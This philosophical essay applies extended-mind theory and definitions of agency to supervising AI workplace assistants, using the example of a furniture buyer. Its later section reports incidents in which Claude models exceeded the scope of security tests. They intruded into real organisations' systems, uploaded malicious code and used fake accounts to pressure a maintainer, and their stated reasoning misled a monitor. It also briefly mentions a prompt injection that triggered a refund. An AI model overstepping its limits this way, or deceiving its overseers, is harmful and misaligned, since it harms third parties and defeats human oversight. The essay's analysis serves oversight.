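An assistant can therefore do two different things in the same afternoon that her employer would call drafting. On this account, word-by-word drafting fits the older categories badly because Otto's notebook never suggests anything, and the colleague at the conference is an autonomous person, while Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that a language model is one.

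The sense of authorship is the weak point for an overseer, because the buyer might accept a suggestion that turns "we could order 400" into "we will order 400" and still feel that she wrote every word. Thirty small suggestions give her thirty chances to object, compared with one for a complete email, but she may well read the complete email more carefully. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves warn that feeling like the author doesn't guarantee the result is authentically one's own. A record of which suggestions she changed or rejected would be better evidence than asking her whether the email feels like hers.

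### Eight hours of unseen choices

Now suppose the buyer asks the assistant at nine in the morning to find a new source of oak table legs, then leaves for a trade fair. By five, the assistant has read forty catalogues, ruled out every firm without a sustainable timber certificate, asked six others for quotes, hinted to one of them that a larger order might follow, and picked a supplier, but the buyer sees only its choice and the price.

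The first step of the test takes some work because the day contains many processes. The hint about a larger order was an act in the world, since it was sent in an email. Ruling out firms and ranking quotes would clearly count as cognitive if they happened in a person's head, but it is unclear whose thinking they would be, because there are two ways to imagine them there.

They might resemble unconscious processing. A person can give up on a problem, spend the day on something else and have the answer come to her in the evening. She wasn't aware of the work and can't list the options she rejected, but nobody doubts the answer is hers. If cognition doesn't have to be conscious, the choice isn't someone else's just because the buyer never saw the forty catalogues.

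Or they might resemble a second decision-maker inside the buyer's head. While she walks around the trade fair, something in her brain might settle a trade-off between price and certificates that she has never considered, decide what to let a supplier believe about her future orders, and announce a winner at five o'clock. She could reasonably deny that she did this thinking, even though it happened in her head.

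One way to choose between these readings is to change something halfway through the search. Suppose the buyer hears at noon that the company will stop making oak tables. If she were doing the search in her own mind, the news would probably end it, since a person's beliefs and plans usually affect each other without anyone passing on a message. The assistant, however, may keep searching until somebody tells it to stop. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* gives a general reason why this difference matters, which is that records in a notebook may not count as beliefs because they lack the right relations to the person's other mental states.

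The noon test isn't decisive. People sometimes drive to their old office the week after a move, so part of a single mind can also act on outdated information. And an assistant that reads the buyer's messages might learn about the oak tables before she does. But an assistant that usually misses such changes looks much more like a second decision-maker than like her own unconscious.

Neither reading gives much support to leaving the checking to the buyer. If the eight hours are like her unconscious, she can't inspect them, just as she can't watch herself retrieve a memory. If they are like a second decision-maker, she could inspect them in principle, but only with access to the record and the time to read it. She didn't check the choice on either reading, though the two differ on whether it was hers.

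Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, draw a distinction between offloading and uploading that helps in thinking about long tasks. Someone *offloads* a task when she arranges her surroundings to make it easier, for example by sticking a note on the front door to remind her to buy milk. A function is *uploaded* when social and technological change moves all of it into the environment, as happened with storing phone numbers. Other people can then share and inherit the function. If the furniture company's next buyer takes over the assistant and never learns to negotiate, negotiating will be something the company's software does for whoever holds the job. Constant and colleagues would still call it a cognitive extension, but not one specific to any individual, so it would be odd to treat it as part of the new buyer's mind in particular.

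### How closely the process has to match

Rupert, who defends embedded cognition, objects that notebooks don't behave like human memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as John and his wife Sally. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, so that John is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than they learned the old ones, because the old ones interfere. Someone who writes both lists down can look at the second list and get the answer right the first time.

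In another experiment, people who made up their own sentence linking two words, such as "cow" and "ball", remembered the pair better than people who read a sentence somebody else had written. There is no reason to expect this effect with a notebook, since a sentence on a page is equally easy to read whoever composed it. Rupert concludes that human memory and external records are different kinds of thing, because human memory can't avoid such quirks, which would be hard to produce in external records even on purpose.

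Clark answers that this is the wrong level of detail. Otto's notebook doesn't have to reproduce the quirks of human memory, as long as its information is available to guide what he does. Chalmers adds that requiring a human psychological profile leads to an implausible "human chauvinism". That requirement would imply that an alien who never confused John's wives had no memory.

But Rupert thinks a looser description explains too little. If remembering just means having access to information, then a man who lives in a library remembers everything on its shelves. To predict what he can do, we need to know that he has to look things up, and the loose description leaves that out. The philosopher Michael Wheeler calls this the Rupert Dilemma. The notebook doesn't count as memory under a fine-grained description, and a description coarse enough to include it has no scientific use.

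Language models complicate this exchange. Rupert could assume that notepads don't generate associations by themselves. The buyer's assistant does, and it might mix up a supplier's old and new prices if both are in its notes. Her employer could test this by running the remarriage experiment on it. If the assistant got confused, that would be a good reason to check its answers about prices, but weak evidence that its memory is hers. An overseer needs to understand in detail how the assistant's memory works so that she knows which mistakes to expect, whatever she thinks about the boundaries of the mind.

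### What a loose description lets in

Sprevak raises the opposite problem, that Clark's coarse description would make almost anything part of the mind. Drayson (2010) sets out Sprevak's argument in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*. It starts from functionalism, the view that something is a mental state of a certain type because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Many functionalists want to allow that Martians with very different insides could have beliefs.

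Suppose a Martian's brain stores memories as ink marks. If those are memories, Otto's notebook should qualify too, which supports Clark's view. But a Martian's brain might also contain a process that calculates the dates of the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. The Martian has this process by genetic accident, has never used it and doesn't know it exists. If it is one of the Martian's cognitive processes, then by parity an unused calendar program on someone's desktop computer is one of that person's cognitive processes. Sprevak considers this conclusion absurd, and he thinks no moderate version of the extended mind can avoid it.

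An AI assistant has many abilities that its user has never used, like the unused calendar program in Sprevak's example. The buyer's assistant can presumably explain chess openings and write a sonnet in Hungarian, though she has never asked it to. Sprevak's reasoning implies that these abilities already count as hers.

The obvious defence is to invoke the coupling conditions, since she doesn't constantly consult the assistant about sonnets. Sprevak replies that this violates parity, because many mental processes inside the head would fail the same conditions. People don't automatically endorse whatever they imagine, for instance. Drayson thinks Sprevak has misread Clark and Chalmers, who offered the conditions as features of stored beliefs, not as requirements for cognition in general. Her reading preserves the argument about the notebook, but defenders would still have to work out a separate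 list of conditions for every other mental state, which Drayson admits is "a big ask".

Drayson also describes a reply by Wheeler, who points out that a process isn't cognitive just because it happens inside a head, since brains also regulate breathing and digestion. A calendar program that sat in a Martian's brain without affecting anything else might be no more cognitive than digestion. If the program were well integrated with the rest of the Martian's thinking, it would be cognitive, but it would no longer resemble the forgotten program on the desktop. This reply works well for the Hungarian sonnets. It helps less with the search for table legs, because the buyer did ask for that search and will use its result.

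According to Drayson, Sprevak's argument also has a narrower target than he supposes. Clark and Chalmers make one argument about processes, based on Tetris, and another about beliefs, based on Otto. Only the second relies on intuitions about Martians, because the first concerns how cognitive science should explain what real players do. If Drayson is right, the calendar program is a stronger objection to the claim that the assistant's notes are the buyer's beliefs than to the claim that the buyer thinks with the assistant while drafting. Drayson adds that parity creates only a presumption, which a good reason can defeat. One such reason could be that the assistant makes choices the buyer knows nothing about.

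### Parts that help because they differ

Some philosophers who accept extended minds have stopped looking for similarities between inner and outer parts. Sutton's *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity* argues for complementarity, the idea that outside resources can belong to a cognitive system because they do things that brains do badly. Sutton borrows the psychologist Merlin Donald's word "exogram", which means an external symbol and is modelled on "engram", a memory trace in the brain. Exograms last longer than engrams, have more capacity and are easier to move between media. Sutton therefore thinks that the differences Rupert counts against Otto's notebook are much of what makes it worth having. Richard Menary makes a closely related argument about integration, or how inner and outer parts combine into one cognitive whole. As Wheeler explains, these philosophers think that an outside part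 doesn't have to be functionally equivalent to an inner one, and that looking for equivalence may distract from what is most interesting about extended systems.

Complementarity suits AI assistants better than parity does. No buyer could read forty catalogues before lunch, so it doesn't help much to ask what we would say if her brain had done it. But an overseer can't use complementarity to tell an extension from a teammate, because colleagues complement each other too. If the assistant reads the catalogues and the buyer knows which sawmill owner is about to retire, they make a good team, but she could make an equally good one with a junior colleague.

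Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that theories of extended cognition were designed for passive materials, so smoother integration between person and tool could be taken to mean that the tool was responding only to the person. Their counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. She feels completely at one with the racket, while it anticipates her movements and changes her strokes on a scale she isn't fully aware of. Smoother integration with such a device can leave her with less control.

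### Perception and action

Chalmers later came to think that he and Clark had stated their thesis too weakly. Clark had imagined Diva, who loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage and gets it back from a silicon circuit outside her brain. If the circuit connects directly to her neurons, even Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, the thesis's best-known opponents, accept that her thinking extends into it, so the thesis as stated can't be what they dispute. Chalmers also doesn't want to restrict the thesis to existing technology, because its truth would then depend on the date. His colleague Ned Block likes to say that it was false in 1995, when Clark and Chalmers wrote the paper, and has since become true because of smartphones.

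In David Chalmers's restatement of the extended mind thesis, things outside a person can partly constitute that person's mental states and processes "in virtue of the subject's interacting with these entities via perception and action". Otto, who reads and writes in his notebook, and the Tetris player, who sees the shape and presses the button, both meet this condition. Diva neither looks at her circuit nor operates it, so her case no longer supports the thesis.

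Stated this way, the thesis faces the objection Chalmers considers by far the strongest. The mind may be whatever happens between perception and action, which would put anything a person has to look at or operate outside it. Chalmers doesn't think this is fatal, and his best reply is to reject that boundary, even if this means revising some ordinary ideas about the mind, because Otto's notes explain his actions in much the same way as Inga's memories explain hers.

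Under the restatement, an overseer can count how often a user perceives and acts. The buyer does both every few seconds while drafting with suggestions, but in the search for table legs she acts once, at nine, and perceives once, at five. Chalmers sets no minimum, and a defender could point out that Otto keeps his beliefs even if his notebook stays closed for a week. But the notebook doesn't change while it is closed, whereas the assistant makes dozens of choices between the buyer's two moments of contact with it. If contact is what makes an outside thing part of her mind, it is hard to see how contact could make those choices part of it too.

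### Replacing the system with a person

To apply the parity principle, we imagine a process in the outside world taking place in someone's head. To choose oversight for an AI system, we can use a reverse test, which Clark and Chalmers don't propose, and imagine another person doing the system's whole job. Everything else stays the same, so this human assistant has the software's instructions, login and spending power, and the buyer sees no more of his work than she would of the software's. Would a sensible employer supervise the assistant separately from the buyer?

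| Job | Human equivalent | What a sensible employer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the buyer's notes | A filing clerk | Require confidentiality and otherwise leave him to her |
| Drafting replies that she reads | A secretary who prepares letters for her signature | Rely on her to read before signing |
| Eight hours of searching and negotiating | A junior buyer who writes to suppliers himself | Give him his own login and a spending limit, keep his correspondence and have someone review it |

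The test shows that how closely a person relies on a helper has little to do with whether the helper needs supervision. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name. He and his wife Nell went to 36 consecutive Final Fours, the last rounds of the American college championship, and she recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. She may be the best real example of one person serving as another's memory, and nobody would have thought to supervise her for it. If she had also been promising scholarships to players, the university would have wanted to know, no matter how closely he relied on her.

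The test also doesn't require deciding whose thinking the eight-hour search was. An employer supervises the junior buyer because the buyer makes commitments the employer doesn't see, and that reason applies equally to software.

But imagining a person brings in assumptions that don't hold for software, some of which make it look safer than it is. A junior buyer can lose his job, and he usually has some sense of when to phone his boss. He couldn't have obeyed the hidden instruction that led the revenue department's agents to pay a refund, because he couldn't have read it. If he misunderstands the company's deposit policy, only he gets it wrong, but an assistant may repeat the mistake for every employee who uses it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo object to treating generative systems as social partners partly because people can't negotiate how they deal with these systems as they do with one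 another.

Other assumptions make software look harder to supervise than it is. Recording a junior buyer's every keystroke would be treating him badly, and he might well leave. Logging everything the software does probably raises no such problem, though the buyer who uses it might object if the logs included her private notes. Her employer can also give a fresh copy of the assistant the same forty catalogues in a different order and see whether it makes the same choice. That test would be less reliable with a junior buyer, because he would remember his earlier answer.

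## Testing whether the system acts as an agent itself

Imagining a junior buyer in the assistant's place helps an employer decide how to supervise the assistant only if it does what a junior buyer does, which includes working out how to get the job done. The coupling and parity tests don't show whether it does. Coupling scores describe how the buyer treats the assistant, and Otto's notebook scores highly on all of them without doing anything. Rotating a Tetris shape passes the parity test, although the rotation has no goal. An agent working for a stranger could fail both tests while choosing its own steps towards a target. An overseer therefore has to test for agency whatever the earlier results were, by looking at what the system does when circumstances change.

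### What counts as an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would include a motion-sensitive light switch. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The buyer's assistant fits this narrower definition in its third month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's. For example, a robot might navigate a room and perform complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble ours.

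*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that is easier to test, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may block it perfectly, but making the pipe wider would not change the rock.

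Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

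and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter makes the cheese much likelier to be on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will aim left. The experimenter could instead leave the cheese alone and make the ice worse, so that p = 0.25. Then the mouse does better by aiming away from the cheese and slipping into it. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do just as well as a real one on the original floor, but it would go on turning right after either change.

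The mouse has to know about the change, or have enough trials to learn about it. If a test changes the world without giving the system any way to find out, almost any system will look like a simple mechanism rather than an agent.

The definition gives odd results for simple machines. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error with rewards. Training adapts the system to its environment, but the finished system usually stops adapting, so the agent is the training process, and generally not the finished system.

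An assistant built on a language model is harder to classify. Its training has normally finished too, but people can still tell it in ordinary language that its actions now have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them this. If the buyer's assistant reads that a supplier has closed and writes to another one, the deployed system has adapted without retraining.

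### A test with a closed supplier

Suppose the furniture company wants to test two systems that reorder brass hinges, a script and an AI assistant. Each may use any of four approved suppliers and spend up to a fixed sum. The testers use copies of the suppliers' websites, so no real supplier receives an order. They run each system 50 times with the usual supplier's site open and 50 times with it closed. These results are invented:

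| Usual supplier's site | Script | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 orders, all with the usual supplier | 50 orders, all with the usual supplier |
| Closed | No orders; it stops every time | 41 orders, all with other approved suppliers |

The first row matters because a system that picked suppliers at random would also place some orders during the closure. The assistant used one supplier consistently until that supplier became useless, so the closure is the likely reason for the switch. Its success rate was 82%, but with only 50 runs, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The script's 50 failures are no more informative than a single failure would be, because a fixed program does the same thing every time in identical conditions.

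The result is good evidence that the assistant's choice of supplier depends on whether that choice leads to an order. It doesn't show that the assistant is conscious, wants the hinges, or would cope with a different kind of change. A programmer could add a line that makes the script try the next supplier on the list, and the script might then place all 50 orders and outperform the assistant. The testers should try several changes, including some that nobody prepared for, because one change can't distinguish an agent from a script whose author anticipated it.

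| Change | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The usual supplier now sells hinges only in boxes of 1,000 | Whether the system adapts to a problem that nobody listed |
| The usual supplier confirms orders but no longer delivers | Whether it is pursuing hinges or only confirmed orders |
| The buyer writes that the company no longer needs hinges | Whether it drops the goal |
| All four approved suppliers close, but a fifth, unapproved one is open | Whether it respects its limits when it can't succeed within them |

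The change to deliveries follows a method Kenton and colleagues use to tell goals from means. They cut the link between the two and see what the system still responds to. Normally a confirmed order leads to a delivery, so a system pursuing either one behaves the same way. If the assistant reads that deliveries have stopped but keeps ordering from that supplier, it was probably pursuing confirmations.

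Closing all four approved suppliers tests safety more than agency, because a system that orders from a fifth, unapproved supplier is no more of an agent than one that stops and tells the buyer. The testers should therefore read the logs of the nine runs in which the assistant placed no order. It might have reloaded a dead page for an hour, or it might have asked the buyer what to do, which she may well prefer to an order with a supplier she hardly knows. The number of completed orders measures competence at ordering, and a very competent agent can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

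The testers also have to decide what to record. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a model of the situation omits someone's decision, their method will wrongly label the effects of that decision as decisions. Suppose the buyer was watching and emailed the assistant the name of another supplier each time the first one failed. If the testers recorded only the orders, they would attribute her choice to the assistant.

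### Degrees of agency

A script with a list of alternative suppliers adapts more than a script without one, but less than the assistant does. Because systems differ by degree in this way, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5.

| Property | Level 0 | Level 5 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts only as its principal dictates | Performs all tasks without oversight | How closely people need to monitor it |
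| Efficacy | Can only observe | Has comprehensive control of a physical environment | How strong the safeguards need to be |
| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | How hard it is to verify that it does what people want |
| Generality | Can't perform a task in any domain | Performs every human cognitive task | Whether rules for one sector are enough |

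Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of some older systems show why a single threshold would be arbitrary. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. The original ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose adding up the levels, but suppose a regulator did and called any system with a total of 9 or more an agent. ChatGPT would qualify with 10, while AlphaGo would fall short with 7. Requiring level 3 for autonomy instead would reverse the result, and neither rule is obviously better.

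*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) also rejects a single scale. It describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of this independently. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain directs its movement towards a goal.

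*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, sets a minimum for agency and allows degrees above it. An agent must have at least some perception, intent, constraints, feedback and way of weighing what matters in the situation. A system that lacks any of these isn't an agent, however capable it is. The vacuum cleaner might fail this test, since it is hard to find anything in it that weighs what matters. Chai and Railton could therefore count it as an agent when Ferreira would not, even if they agreed about everything it does.

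A company still needs a rule for deciding which systems to examine, and "pursues a goal over several steps and adapts" is a reasonable one. But it shouldn't give the same supervision to every system that meets this test, because even a robot vacuum can meet it. The company also needs to notice when a system's profile changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that this can happen without a change of model, when an agent gains software tools, memory or better reasoning, or is made available to hundreds of millions of users.

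The most important change in an office assistant is probably gaining the power to act without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. The other properties cause harm mostly through what the system can affect, and a person can still reject a bad plan if the system only proposes it. The buyer's assistant gained this power over routine emails in the second month and over negotiations in the third.

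Memory also makes a difference, and so would the ability to start work unprompted. Ferreira calls deciding whether to act at all the "activation problem", and thinks most current agents leave it to a request, a schedule or some other trigger. His example is a personal assistant that notices a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages and a health alert close together, and has to decide which to raise, when, and whether to stay silent. An assistant that opened negotiations by itself because timber had become cheaper would take over the decision to begin, which the buyer still made in the third month.

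A system's generality matters less when assessing a single deployment. An assistant's ability to write poetry doesn't put a company's suppliers at risk, but a regulator has more reason to worry about a model that works in every sector at once.

The efficacy scale also fits office work awkwardly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments by whether the system acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or in the physical world. A bank transfer made by software fits none of these, since it involves no human intermediary and moves nothing physical. They suggest that others could extend the measure of efficacy to include speed, scale and reversibility. Reversibility would be the most useful addition for the furniture company, which can delete a bad draft but may not be able to get a payment back.

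### Where the agency lies

Even if the assistant passes all of these tests, someone might argue that the agency belongs to the buyer, or to the buyer and the assistant together.

One position in philosophy places agency only in the human part of an extended system, on the grounds that acting autonomously involves experiencing oneself as the source of one's actions, which a notebook or a program can't do. Part of the argument comes from Chalmers, who accepts that beliefs can extend beyond the body but argues that consciousness can't. Conscious information has to be directly available for controlling what a person does, he argues, and she has to read a notebook before she can use what is in it. If Otto commits a crime and remembers it only because he wrote it in his notebook, a court should punish Otto, and sentencing the notebook too would be absurd.

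This seems right about Otto, but it doesn't make the assistant's choices the buyer's. Suppose a woman controls her wheelchair with signals from her brain. She intends to go forward, but a fault makes the wheelchair take over, and it happens to go forward anyway. The movement matches her intention, but it is odd to call it her action, because the fault came between the two. Similarly, the assistant might pick a supplier that the buyer would have liked but had formed no intention about. If agency requires conscious experience, perhaps nobody picked the supplier in the full sense, but the buyer's employer would still want someone to check the choice.

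*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the person and the device as one hybrid agent. It uses A[E] for a person A extended by a device E, and A+E for two agents acting together. On its account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and act on the result. A device can supply an ability the person lacks. The paper imagines Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take them into account, which makes him responsible for his behaviour in situations where he wasn't before.

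A device can also take these capacities away. Reko, another of their characters, gets an assistant that plans his day and suggests replies to his messages. It works well until he begins to feel he is no longer in charge of his decisions. Telakivi and colleagues suggest that Riku's helmet belongs to the agent, while Reko's device obstructs the agent. They reason that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent, and Reko's device only interferes with his.

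That is coherent but inconvenient for oversight, because an overseer has to know whether a device is doing its user good before saying where the agent ends. The hybrid also covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because Telakivi and colleagues adopt Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule that an extender must lack autonomy. The buyer and her negotiating assistant therefore look more like A+E. Telakivi and colleagues add that what makes up a cognitive system and what makes up an agent are separate questions, so even a perfect coupling score would not settle what makes up the agent.

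Kenton and colleagues modelled a human and a robot with the same goal, where the robot has to learn the human's preferences by observing her decisions. Their method unintentionally produced something like a hybrid, because it assigned every decision to a single agent. They call this result incorrect, since the case breaks one of the method's assumptions, and hope to correct it in later work. An assistant with exactly the same goal as the buyer could produce the same error, so a shared goal is poor evidence that two systems are one agent.

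Other critics deny that language models have any goals of their own. Chai and Railton partly agree about current AI agents, since people mostly set the final goals and the systems form subgoals and plans. But a junior buyer's employer also sets his targets, and still supervises him because of how he might meet them. The denial is more convincing about a bare language model than about a deployed assistant, whose harness keeps track of the target. Ferreira similarly argues that a model may reason fluently without keeping any lasting commitments, and that agency depends on how a system's parts work together.

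Some writers on AI alignment argue that goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out a plan are separable parts of agency. People already divide these parts among themselves. A client might supply the goal and a management consultant the plan, and the executor of a will carries out the wishes of someone who has died. With AI, a company could keep the goal in a written document, have one model propose plans and have a separate program send the emails. The company should then test the whole arrangement, which might pass the hinge test even though no component would pass it alone.

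Separation also gives the company a way to reduce the system's agency. If the company removes the program that sends emails, the rest of the system can only give advice, as in Karnofsky's separable last step. But training a good general planner might also give it aims that nobody intended, and those aims could affect its plans even if the planner can't carry them out.

### Whether oversight needs more than functional agency

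All of these tests concern how a system behaves. Whether the assistant experiences anything may matter a great deal for whether anyone could wrong it or sensibly blame it, but it matters much less for deciding whether to keep its emails. If the assistant orders 10,000 hinges instead of 1,000, the company has the same problem whether or not the assistant experienced placing the order.

Functional agency isn't enough to justify close supervision, as the vacuum cleaner shows, and it isn't always necessary either. A payroll script isn't an agent, but someone should monitor it because it could pay everyone twice. Agency adds a particular reason for supervision, which is that testing a system's usual method doesn't help much in predicting what it will do when that method stops working.

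Overseers also need to know what a system responds to. Two assistants might be equally good at finding another supplier, while only one of them stops at a spending limit. Some incidents that came to light in 2026 suggest that asking an assistant what it is trying to do, or reading its reasoning, can mislead overseers about this.

### Claude's intrusions during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human intervened.

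Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

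One could read these intrusions as the testers' own actions, carried out through the models. The testers chose the task and started the runs, and the models worked without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic also found that the models never left the assigned task and had no detectable goals beyond it. On this reading, the intrusions were the testers' actions even if they didn't intend them, just as a farmer who loses control of a stubble fire has burned down her neighbour's barn without meaning to.

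Anthropic tested whether the models would act differently given different evidence by restarting them from points in the original runs and editing the evidence in front of them. This is close to the experiment needed to apply Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the evidence that the environment was real became clearer, but it stopped when that evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's original decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

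The models' responses to the evidence can explain the differences in these comparisons, but the testers' task can't, because it was the same throughout. The testers also had no contact with the models for hours, never picked the real targets, and had planned an exercise against a fictional one, so it is hard to count the choice of targets as an extension of their own action. Some caution is needed because Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has arranged for the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently.

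Mythos 5 also shows that an agent that adapts isn't necessarily safe. When one approach to its task failed, it looked for another, as the hinge assistant did. Evidence that it might harm real people did little to change its behaviour until the evidence was conclusive. It would have scored well on a test that counted only completed tasks. Anthropic has since added a test whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope, like closing all four approved suppliers and leaving the fifth open. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour roughly 30% of the time, though it is unclear how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

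The models' explanations of their behavior were unreliable. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

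The extended-action reading looks a little stronger in a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it considers the episode important beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks to do unsupervised.

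The testers wanted none of those nine results. The split between 9 runs and 34 doesn't by itself show agency, since a faulty machine can also misbehave at random. The fake accounts are much better evidence, because they make sense only as a step towards getting the code accepted, and the model took that step because a person was blocking the code.

The testers made this possible by giving the model internet access, but the fake accounts were not their idea. They are still responsible, just as an employer is still responsible for a junior buyer who chose the supplier himself.

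## Deciding whom the system acts for and who answers for it

A junior buyer works for the employer who hired him. It is harder to say whom an AI assistant works for when it runs on a developer's servers, because several parties can tell it what to do and some of them can also change how it works.

### Who gives the assistant its orders

The furniture buyer tells her assistant what to order. Her company, as the deployer, decides which mailbox it can open and how much it can spend, and writes its standing instructions. The developer trains the model and updates it. Suppose the buyer wants a deal by Friday and the company requires three quotes for any order over $5,000. By Thursday evening the assistant has two. If it waits for a third, it may miss her deadline, and if it accepts one of the two, it breaks the company's rule. Making up a third quote would appear to meet both requirements, but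 the developer has trained the model not to fabricate documents.

Human agents can also act for several people at once. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyzes AI using the common law of agency, the rules for people who act on others' behalf. Under those rules, several people can appoint one agent for the same transaction, as coprincipals, and the agent's relationship to each of them can change as the deal goes on. The developer doesn't fit the role of coprincipal well, because it has no interest in whether the company buys hinges, yet it influences what the assistant will refuse to do. It is more like an employment agency that supplied the junior buyer, except that it can retrain the assistant overnight without telling the company.

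A supplier isn't a principal, but his emails reach the model as text, just as the buyer's instructions do, so the model can mistake them for instructions. The same weakness let a citizen's attachment trigger a refund from the revenue department's agents.

Each party can prevent different failures, which is a reasonable guide to who should answer for them first.

| Party | What it controls | A failure it should answer for first |
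|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the target and how much she reads | Asking for the wrong hinges |
| Deployer | Accounts, spending limits, standing instructions and logs | Letting the assistant commit sums that nobody meant it to commit |
| Developer | Training and updates | Releasing an update that misreads suppliers' terms |

Several parties may share the blame for one failure, as they would if a faulty update got past both the company and the buyer.

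### Whether a shared system can be part of one person

If the assistant were part of the buyer's mind, it would presumably act for her, as her memory does. But the extended mind thesis is ambiguous about whose mind gets extended. When Otto relies on his notebook, the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street might belong to Otto, or to a larger thing made up of Otto and the notebook, which we can call Otto+.

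Aizawa's example of a student named Otis favours attributing knowledge to a person and his tools together rather than to the person alone. Instead of studying for his organic chemistry exam, Otis copies the textbook onto cards and consults them in the exam. If the cards are part of his mind, Otis seems to know a lot of organic chemistry, which is hard to believe even if he has relied on such cards for years. It is easier to accept that Otis+, the combination of Otis and his cards, knows the answers and Otis doesn't. Likewise, Otto's notebook helps him cope with Alzheimer's disease but doesn't cure it.

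Clark and Chalmers would answer that Otto himself is the combination of man and notebook. A defender can add that Otto+ inherits the earlier Otto's memories and plans, and that this psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. But the man without the notebook is also continuous with the earlier Otto. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's version of the view, continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch, and here it seems to branch.

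A company's assistant makes the problem harder because several people use it. The buyer and the warehouse manager both look up delivery times in it. If it extends both their minds, one stored delivery time is part of two people's memories, and the manager can change what the buyer believes by correcting an entry. A defender of this view could accept that, since a married couple might share a diary in the same way. But it seems more natural to compare the staff and their assistant to the ship's crew that Hutchins studied. He attributed the navigating to the whole team, which doesn't imply that any one sailor includes the others.

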